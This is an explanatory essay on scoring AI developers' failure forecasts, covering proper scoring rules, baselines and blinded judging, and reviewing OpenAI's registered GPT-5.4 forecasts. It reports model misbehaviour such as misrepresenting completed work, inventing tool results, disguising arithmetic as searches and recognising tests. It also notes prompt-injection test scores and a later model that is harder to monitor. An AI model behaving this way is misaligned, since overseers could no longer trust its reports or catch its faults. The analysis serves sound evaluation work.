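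People who maintain computer systems face the same trade-off, because they can't fix every known flaw before attackers use some of them. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) defines coverage as the share of exploited flaws that a team's strategy would have fixed, and calls precision "efficiency". *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that a team fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale, would have covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but would have had to fix about 110,000 flaws, 58.1% of all those published. It also reports that a team fixing the flaws with the highest probabilities under the third version of EPSS would have reached 90.4% coverage at 24.1% efficiency. A longer list of flaws to fix raises coverage but lowers precision, and a team can improve both only by ranking the flaws better.

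### Calibration

The outsider needs both developers' probabilities to find out whether A or B ranks failures better. Suppose B's 12 predictions all appear on A's list of 200, and the outsider asks both developers for a probability on each item. A has no idea which will happen and gives each one 7%. B gives 50% to its own 12 and 4% to the other 188. Eight of those 188 come true.

Both developers are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a certain probability happen about that often. Of A's 7% predictions, 7% came true. Of B's predictions, 50% of those made at 50% came true, as did 4.3% of those made at 4%. Calibration is worth checking because a developer that had put 50% on all 200 items would be badly calibrated, but it does not distinguish A from B.

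*Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains on half of all days. One forecaster is certain every day and always right, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but only the first helps you decide whether to take an umbrella.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which awards the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, someone who says 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus illustrates the problem with a fair die. The chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, while an honest one averages 0.72.

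Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. The two best known are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

In this form, lower scores are better, though some sources reverse the sign. If the engineer's 60% prediction comes true, she scores 0.16 on the Brier rule and 0.51 on the logarithmic rule. If it fails, she scores 0.36 and 0.92. The table shows her expected scores if she believes 60% but states a different probability.

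| Probability she states | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.39 | 1.85 |

These rules separate the two developers. Over the 200 items, A's average Brier score is 0.065 and B's is 0.053. On the logarithmic rule, A scores 0.25 and B 0.21. The Brier score also splits into parts that show where B's advantage comes from, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains:

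Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and here it is 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.065, for both developers. Both have a reliability of almost zero. A's resolution is zero because A gave every item the same probability, while B's is 0.012, which accounts for all of B's lead.

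The logarithmic rule suits rare failures better than the Brier rule does. Suppose a developer gives a dangerous failure a probability of 0.1%, a rival gives it 1%, and the failure then happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.998 and 0.980, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6. A developer that said 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Metaculus avoids this by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

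The logarithmic rule also works for predicted failure rates. Williams and colleagues used it to test OpenAI's predictions. If a developer predicts that a share p of replies will fail, and a sample of N replies contains K failures, the score is

−[K ln(p) + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

To predict a failure rate from K failures in N replies, Williams and colleagues used (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N. With no failures in 1,000 replies, the predicted rate is about 0.05% rather than zero.

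A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report the probabilities they believe only if their reward rises in proportion to their score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) explains that a prize for the winner alone encourages forecasters who are slightly behind to state extreme probabilities and hope to get lucky. A regulator that approved every developer whose score passed a cutoff would create a similar incentive.

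To discourage the exaggerated forecasts that Chan feared, a regulator could also judge the reasoning behind each forecast, or look for developers that consistently overestimate, as he suggests. MacKay describes a proper scoring rule for rare disasters, such as earthquakes, that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who gives the disaster a probability of q scores 1 − q if it doesn't happen and 1 − q + ln(q) if it does. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by almost 0.1 if there is no disaster, but if there is one, the ln(q) term subtracts 2.3 instead of 13.8. Honest forecasts still score best on average.

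### What should the score be compared with?

The average Brier score of 0.053 means little on its own, since a forecaster who gave every item 7% would have scored 0.065. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of questions, because some sets are easier. Forecasters who choose their own questions can exploit this by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) dealt with this problem by comparing the scores of people on a forecasting website within each question. An AI developer nearly always chooses its own questions, so it needs a baseline, meaning another forecast of the same events.

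For a failure rate, the simplest baseline is to predict the same rate as the last model's. If the old chatbot failed in 30 of every 100,000 replies and the new one fails in 33, a developer's prediction of 25 was fairly close but less accurate than repeating the old figure. This baseline is hard to beat when models change little, and on average OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 did not beat it. A baseline of 50%, as in Chan's exercise, is much too easy to beat for rare failures. On a Metaculus score that uses it, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to a failure that doesn't happen earns 99 of a possible 100 points.

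For predictions about new kinds of failure there may be no earlier figure to copy, so the baseline has to come from an outside forecaster. Suppose four of the company's forty predictions have resolved:

| Prediction | Company | Outsider | Outcome | Company's Brier score | Outsider's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails in spreadsheets | 60% | 5% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Harmful advice in a rare language | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
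| More flattery than the last version | 70% | 50% | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | 97% | 97% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 0.69 | 1.24 |

The company leads the outsider by 0.55. If it had added 96 more predictions as safe as the one about a published jailbreak, its average Brier score would have improved from 0.17 to 0.008, but its lead would still be 0.55 because the outsider would have found those predictions just as easy.

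Under the logarithmic rule, the company's lead on the spreadsheet prediction is ln(0.60/0.05), or ln 12, where 12 is the same likelihood ratio the engineer got from a single hit. Adding the leads on all four predictions is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios, which gives only about 8 because the company was wrong about flattery. A company that announced only the spreadsheet result would be claiming a ratio of 12 instead of 8.

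Some forecasters calculate a "skill score" by dividing their lead over the baseline by the baseline's score. MacKay warns that this can make a proper scoring rule improper when the baseline varies from event to event. Subtracting the baseline's score is safer because the developer's predictions can't change it.

### Predicted faults that the company fixes

If the company extends its filter to uploaded files before the laboratory runs the spreadsheet test, only a few of the 200 requests may succeed. The engineer's prediction then looks wrong because the company acted on it.

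Doctors have the same problem with programs that predict how patients will fare. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the program seems to have exaggerated the risk. As a result, the programs that lead to the best treatment can appear the least accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified setting. If a program is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed what happens to patients, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. By the same logic, a developer whose predicted failures all turn up in the released product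 at the predicted rates probably did little about them.

The scorer can't correct for this by scaling down all the developer's probabilities. According to *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, this adjustment works if patients received the treatment at random and it helped everyone equally. Developers usually fix the most serious faults first, so their choice of which faults to fix isn't random.

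The best solution is for the developer to keep the old chatbot for testing, as the engineer's entry requires. Hospitals don't have this option because they can't keep an untreated copy of a patient. Testing the old chatbot also removes a bad incentive, because if the scorer looked only at the public chatbot, the company could improve its score by leaving the fault in place.

A snapshot doesn't help with predictions about what real users will encounter, because users move to the repaired version. For these, the developer can state one probability for each course it might take:

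- If the filter still ignores uploaded files on 1 April, users will report at least 20 phishing spreadsheets that month: 50%.
- If the company has extended the filter by then, they will report at least 20: 5%.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend the medical version of conditional prediction, which forecasts a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. A prediction is scored only if its condition is met. An AI developer controls the condition, so it could avoid an unwelcome result by making a trivial change to the filter. The prediction's text therefore has to define what counts as extending the filter, and the scorer should report how many predictions never resolved.

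Publishing a prediction can also make it come true. If the company announced that it expected trouble with spreadsheets, attackers would try spreadsheets. Publishing only a hash of the prediction until the test is over prevents this.

### Failures that nobody looks for

Coverage depends on how many vulnerabilities people find. If users and researchers had found only 6 of the 15, and B had predicted all 6, its coverage would be 100%. A developer can therefore raise its coverage by discouraging outside testers. It can also predict that a failure will be rare and then never measure how often it occurs.

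Someone other than the developer should therefore search for vulnerabilities, with a budget fixed in advance. Using two teams that work separately also makes it possible to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 vulnerabilities and the other finds 10, with 7 in common, so they find 15 between them. The second team found 7 of the first team's 12, so it probably finds about 58% of all vulnerabilities. If its 10 are 58% of the total, there are about 17, and both teams missed about 2. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

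The searchers should also state the rarest failure they could have detected. Williams and colleagues did this when they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above a stated rate. They decided to count a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 replies. A kind that occurs in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so their chance of missing any of them at that rate was at most 5%. Their prediction didn't cover rarer kinds. The calculation assumes that their audit notices every kind that appears at least ten times, which is a strong assumption because the software is looking for problems nobody has described.

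Developers may also leave out awkward questions. An outsider can write some of the questions and publish the ones the developer declined to answer. In its tournaments, Metaculus gives forecasters zero for each question they skip, the same score they would get for matching the average forecaster, and it awards prizes in a way that encourages them to answer every question.

### Who decides what came true?

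The inventor Ray Kurzweil later graded his own predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 of them "entirely correct". Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* gives his total successes as 102 of 108, or 127 of 147 in another count.

Armstrong split the book into 172 predictions and recruited volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42% of them as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Slightly more than 10% were impossible to decide. Neither group's share of true predictions came close to Kurzweil's figure. The volunteers may have made mistakes, though. Readers of the post suggested that some of them didn't know how far certain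 technologies had spread, and that vague predictions could be read generously or strictly.

Medical researchers have measured how much judges' expectations affect trial results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports on trials with yes-or-no outcomes that required judgement. When judges knew which patients had received the new treatment, the odds ratio was on average 0.64 times that in trials with blinded judges, which made treatments look better than they were. That figure comes from a single study and has a wide range, from 0.43 to 0.96. In four other studies that combined judgement calls with objective outcomes, blinding made almost no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reviewed comparisons within the same trials and concluded that unblinded judges probably lead researchers to overstate benefits.

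An independent judge is most important for predictions about behavior such as flattery, where a reader has to decide how much praise is too much. A rule such as "the email asks for a password" leaves less room for bias. The judges should not know the probability or the threshold, and the laboratory can mix in replies from older chatbots so that they don't know which model they are judging. Several judges working separately are better than one. Open Philanthropy describes a panel of eight experts who each rated 100 old technology forecasts on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate only if its average rating reached "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

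Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label replies, with instructions they fixed in advance. Nobody could then adjust the instructions to suit the results, but the judge was still the developer's own product. An outside laboratory could check a sample of GPT-5's labels.

### How many predictions are enough?

MacKay won his mathematics department's staff tournament for forecasting the 2010 football World Cup. His lead over 64 matches was 0.002 on a Brier-type score. He estimated that only a lead of about 0.02 would have shown that the winner was the best forecaster, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He also calculated that someone whose probabilities are always wrong by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

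The number of predictions a developer needs to make depends on how much more often they come true than those of a developer who could pass only by luck. Suppose two developers each put 60% on every prediction. One is well calibrated, and the other's predictions come true less than 60% of the time. They need to make enough predictions for an outsider to set a pass mark for the number of hits so that the calibrated developer passes at least four times in five and the other passes at most one time in 20.

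| How often the other developer's predictions come true | Resolved predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 |
| 30% | about 17 |
| 40% | about 40 |
| 50% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |

Four predictions are enough in the first row because a developer that is right 5% of the time will rarely get two hits out of four. A developer can therefore build a record most quickly with predictions that surprise outsiders. A developer whose predictions are close to what everyone expects would need hundreds of them to show that it knows more than others.

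Checking calibration across a whole range of probabilities takes more predictions. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, to test a medical prediction model. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites similar advice, which also calls for at least 100 cases without the event. A developer whose predictions come true 7% of the time, like A's, would need about 1,400 predictions to reach 100 events. With smaller samples, even a perfect forecaster can look badly calibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with 100 simulated tests of an accurate model, each on 100 patients.

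All these numbers assume that the predictions are independent, and predictions about one chatbot seldom are. If the filter has a single weakness with uploaded files, separate predictions about spreadsheets, slides and scanned letters will probably succeed or fail together. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the extreme case of someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. The outsider can group predictions that share a cause and count each group roughly as one. If the company's forty predictions form ten groups and it needs about forty independent results, it will have to keep the register for four releases.

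## What happened when OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-5.4?

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model that reasons before answering, in March 2026. Around the same time, its researchers registered forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and they later published these beside the measured rates. Their record includes forecasts they replaced after the release, a transcription error that made their method look better than it was, and one forecast that was off by a factor of 21.

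### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. Instead of writing test questions, they reuse what people have already typed into ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4 they took five steps:

1. They sampled conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous model of this kind, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
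2. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. They ran software that searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list.
4. They had an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list, under fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given label became the forecast.
5. After the release, they had GPT-5 Thinking label real GPT-5.4 replies in the same way and compared the two rates.

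For example, about 25 in every 100,000 replayed replies contained hate speech, so OpenAI forecast a rate of 25 per 100,000. This method scores a developer on what happened in real use, whereas Chan's prediction evaluations would have used a second set of tests.

Replayed conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make every forecast too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests, but recognised conventional tests almost every time.

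The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business customers, software developers who connect to the model directly, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It also excludes every conversation with an attached file, so it could not have included the engineer's spreadsheet attack.

### Three hypotheses and three dates

The researchers registered their forecasts on OSF, with one rate for each of the 20 categories. They fixed the measurement window (from 7 to 21 days after release) and the scoring rule (the logarithmic score). They also registered three hypotheses:

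- **H1:** Simulation forecasts the rates better than simply copying GPT-5.2's rates.
- **H2:** Simulation forecasts them better than Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult past conversations that OpenAI normally uses to test new models. This comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content.
- **H3:** No new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in 0.003% or more of replies, which is about one in 35,000.

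Challenging Prompts gives a failure rate on hard cases, so the researchers had to convert it into a rate for ordinary use. For each category they fitted the line

ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

to the figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They estimated two constants from three points, so H2 sets a fairly low bar.

Williams and colleagues write that they submitted the first entry on 6 March, before the release, but other dates suggest that the release came first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the measurement window, which had to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, because late afternoon on 5 March in California was already 6 March in UTC. It matters little for the scoring, since the entry was still submitted about a week before the window opened.

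On 20 April, more than three weeks after the window closed, the researchers filed new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. They kept the same categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The new forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, although GPT-5.4 had already been in use for six weeks.

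After seeing the outcomes, OpenAI found and corrected two mistakes. It had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which made that baseline too weak. It had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for "fabricated facts" as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured simulation.

| Version | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates (H1) | Simulation against Challenging Prompts (H2) |
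|---|---|---|
| 6 March, original forecasts | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, amended forecasts | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after the team saw the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

If neither method were better, the difference between their scores in any category would be equally likely to favour either one. Reversing the signs of the nine differences for H2 in every possible combination gives 2⁹, or 512, averages. The p-value is the share of these averages that favour simulation at least as strongly as the real result did. That was 3 of the 512 with the April forecasts and 24 after the corrections, which raised the p-value to 0.047.

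The original forecasts therefore supported neither H1 nor H2, and the amended ones supported only H2. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the data, so they say the final H2 result should not be called confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The copying mistake changed simulation's average score on H1 from worse to better than its rival's, because it put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Recalculating the scores shows that this figure alone accounts for the change in H1's average between April and the final version.

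The April forecasts are reasonable evidence about whether the method works, since the team changed the simulation and not the individual numbers. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because other OpenAI staff could watch GPT-5.4 in use throughout those six weeks, and a colleague's impression could have influenced which parts of the simulation the team chose to improve. An outsider testing a claim of foresight should therefore score the March entry.

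For H3, the software that searched real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits the hypothesis. This is weak evidence of foresight because new kinds were rare. The researchers knew of only one significant case in ChatGPT across the four GPT-5 releases they studied. If an uninformed outsider would have given "nothing new" a probability of 70%, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The hypothesis also covered only misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, and not new ways to get disallowed content.

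### The forecasts by category

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows which figure had the better logarithmic score, the forecast or GPT-5.2's old rate.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |
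| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | Old rate |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Old rate |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Forecast |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Forecast |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Forecast |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Forecast |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Forecast |
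| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Old rate |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Old rate |
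| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Forecast |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |

OpenAI says its forecasts across the GPT-5 releases had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The median error for GPT-5.4 was also about 1.5, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gave about the same error. The 1.5 figure therefore shows little about how much simulation improves the forecasts.

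The best forecast in the table is for false statements about tools, where the model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. Copying GPT-5.2's figure would have given a prediction of 65. The simulation predicted 198, and the researchers observed 207. This kind of prediction deserves credit because few outsiders would have guessed that the rate would triple.

The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of 2.5. The resulting loss in the overall score almost exactly cancels the gain on tools, because the logarithmic score depends mostly on common kinds of failure. The forecast for extremism was wrong by a factor of 3.5, but extremism is so rare that this hardly affects the average. The average alone is therefore a poor guide for someone who cares more about extremism than about fabricated facts.

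The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content.

### Direction of change: 92% against 54%

In the most widely quoted result, simulation correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. This result covers only disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

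The 13 cases come from three releases, and the researchers simulated two of them only after the real rates were available. For the four GPT-5.4 cases, simulation got all four right and the Challenging Prompts baseline got two. Three of the baseline's six errors overall concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

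Counting only large changes also makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, simulation was right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59%), which is closer to what a developer could expect. Excluding small changes also favors simulation over GPT-5.2's old rates, because it leaves only the categories where the old rates were off by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation came closer to the true rate than the old rates did in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute simulation's worse results partly to a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate barely changes.

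None of this was part of the registered tests, and public accounts mostly left out the registered results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure and correctly says that OpenAI fixed its forecasts before looking at real data. It doesn't mention that OpenAI had replaced its first forecasts after the release, or that simulation failed to beat the old rates overall. OpenAI's announcement also omits both facts, although the paper includes them. Registration helps readers notice such omissions only if they check the record.

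### Why the calculator forecast missed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

Chance cannot explain the forecast's error. If OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations, the size of its GPT-5.2 sample, the forecast was based on about three replies that showed the behavior, whereas the true rate would have produced about 70.

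To find the cause, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast / observed rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / observed rate)

The first part measures the effect of using older conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same in both runs. The second part measures how far the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT, because the conversations come from the right period. If one part is too high and the other too low, the errors can cancel and make the forecast right by accident.

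The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate is encouraging, but they made it after seeing the results, so only forecasts for a later model can test it.

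Using older conversations also added error, though less. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4 came out. In a typical category, rates varied more while one model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. The researchers now think the most recent conversations may be a better source, but OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

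This entry shows how a register can count against a claim of foresight. If a journalist had exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it already knew about the problem, but it had predicted that the problem would nearly disappear.

### Forecasts in the system card

OpenAI published some of its forecasts in the system card, where anyone could read them without visiting a registry. For each of the 11 categories of disallowed content, it gave the simulated share of replies that would break no rule. For harassment, the share was 99.9441% for GPT-5.2 and 99.9534% for GPT-5.4, so OpenAI forecast a fall from 55.9 violations per 100,000 replies to 46.6. It later measured a rate of 63.4.

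The card's forecasts were for rates to fall in eight of the 11 categories, but six of those eight rates rose. The forecasts had the right direction in only four of the 11. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, the card's forecasts had the right direction in four and the amended April forecasts in seven. The comparison is rough, because the card and the paper give different rates even for GPT-5.2 (59.5 and 88.7 for sexual content, for example). But measuring the changes from the card's own GPT-5.2 figures also gives four out of 11.

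OpenAI made two further predictions in the card. It expected the real rates to be lower than its simulated ones, because ChatGPT has other safeguards besides the model's training. Ten of the 11 measured rates were higher, although they may include some replies that those safeguards then blocked. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour, but it didn't say how large an increase would count. False statements about tools roughly tripled, and extremist content rose about fivefold from a tiny base. OpenAI could call this second prediction right and a critic could call it wrong, whereas readers can use the figures in the same section to check each category.

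### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who had these conversations got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats.

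The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through several OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. For the three releases in the paper, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

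Some forecasts were much less accurate than these averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The six categories most closely linked to tool use and long tasks, which include calculator hacking and fabricated facts, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

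Outsiders also can't see a commercial model's reasoning, which the labelling model normally reads to decide whether the commercial model knew a statement was false. In the paper, hiding the reasoning from the labelling model raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. In the blog post, which covers more models, the error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

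Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an auditing tool built by Anthropic, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with another judge and almost nothing changed, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

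A critic could use WildChat to register a forecast for the next ChatGPT model, but only OpenAI could check it against real use. The critic would do better to predict the model's failure rate on WildChat itself, because anyone with access to the model could check that.

### What can an outsider verify?

Outsiders can check the dates and text of both entries because OSF keeps the old version when an author files an update. They can also see what the researchers changed between March and April and redo much of the arithmetic. For instance, they can reproduce the 24 out of 512 behind the final H2 result from the published score differences.

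Outsiders can't check the outcomes, because OpenAI drew the sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and can't publish them without exposing its users. They also have only the team's word that nobody looked at the outcomes before 21 April. The researchers did disclose two errors that had made their method look better than it was, along with the weaker results that followed, which counts in their favour.

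The labels are harder to trust than the dates, because one of OpenAI's own models produced them and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes can't reveal its mistakes. Suppose the model misses half the harassment. The forecast and the observed rate would both be half what they should be, and the forecast would look just as accurate. A close match shows that the simulation resembled real use according to this model's labels. An outside laboratory could check a sample of the labels on OpenAI's premises, so that no conversations leave the company.

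The registration specified the model, the failures, the measure and the window. But it gave one number per category and no range, so readers can't tell whether the researchers would have counted being off by a factor of 3 as a miss.

### Failures in ordinary use

These forecasts cover how often a model fails in normal use, not vulnerabilities in the sense of repeatable conditions that make it fail. The forecast that about 92 in 100,000 replies would contain disallowed sexual content doesn't identify the requests that would produce it. Attackers appear in the sample only as often as they do among ordinary users, so a new jailbreak that works every time would barely change the rate if few people used it.

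The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to red-teaming.

In separate tests of attacks, GPT-5.4 resisted multi-step jailbreaks slightly better than GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns to the model. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on such attacks through connected services such as email. On attacks through other tools it scored 97.8%, down from 99.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned that these test cases came from the same data used to train the model, so the scores don't show how it would handle new attacks. All of these results are findings from tests rather than predictions. OpenAI could have registered a prediction about what outside testers would achieve,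 but none of the 20 registered categories covers that.

### Later releases

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations through the new model, and the system card reports the estimated rates of disallowed content. The card also covers replays of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents, which can run commands and edit files.

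Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because an unreleased model must not touch real systems, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools. That model gets the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. To measure realism, Williams and colleagues asked a judging model to pick the real session from a pair. The judge wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to chance. More realistic simulations may reduce the kind of error behind the calculator miss. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories of coding work, but the paper gives no real rates for GPT-5.5 for comparison.

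Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's system card, released in September 2026, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the simulation, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares two models on replayed work. It would become a checkable forecast if OpenAI also stated the rate of serious warnings it expected in real use and later published the rate it found.

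GPT-5.4 is the only release for which Williams and colleagues describe registered forecasts. Any developer with a popular chatbot has the private conversations needed to do the same. But this may become harder, because some of the labels depend on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model's measured rate of fabricated facts falls, the model may be more honest, or its fabrications may be harder to detect in its reasoning.
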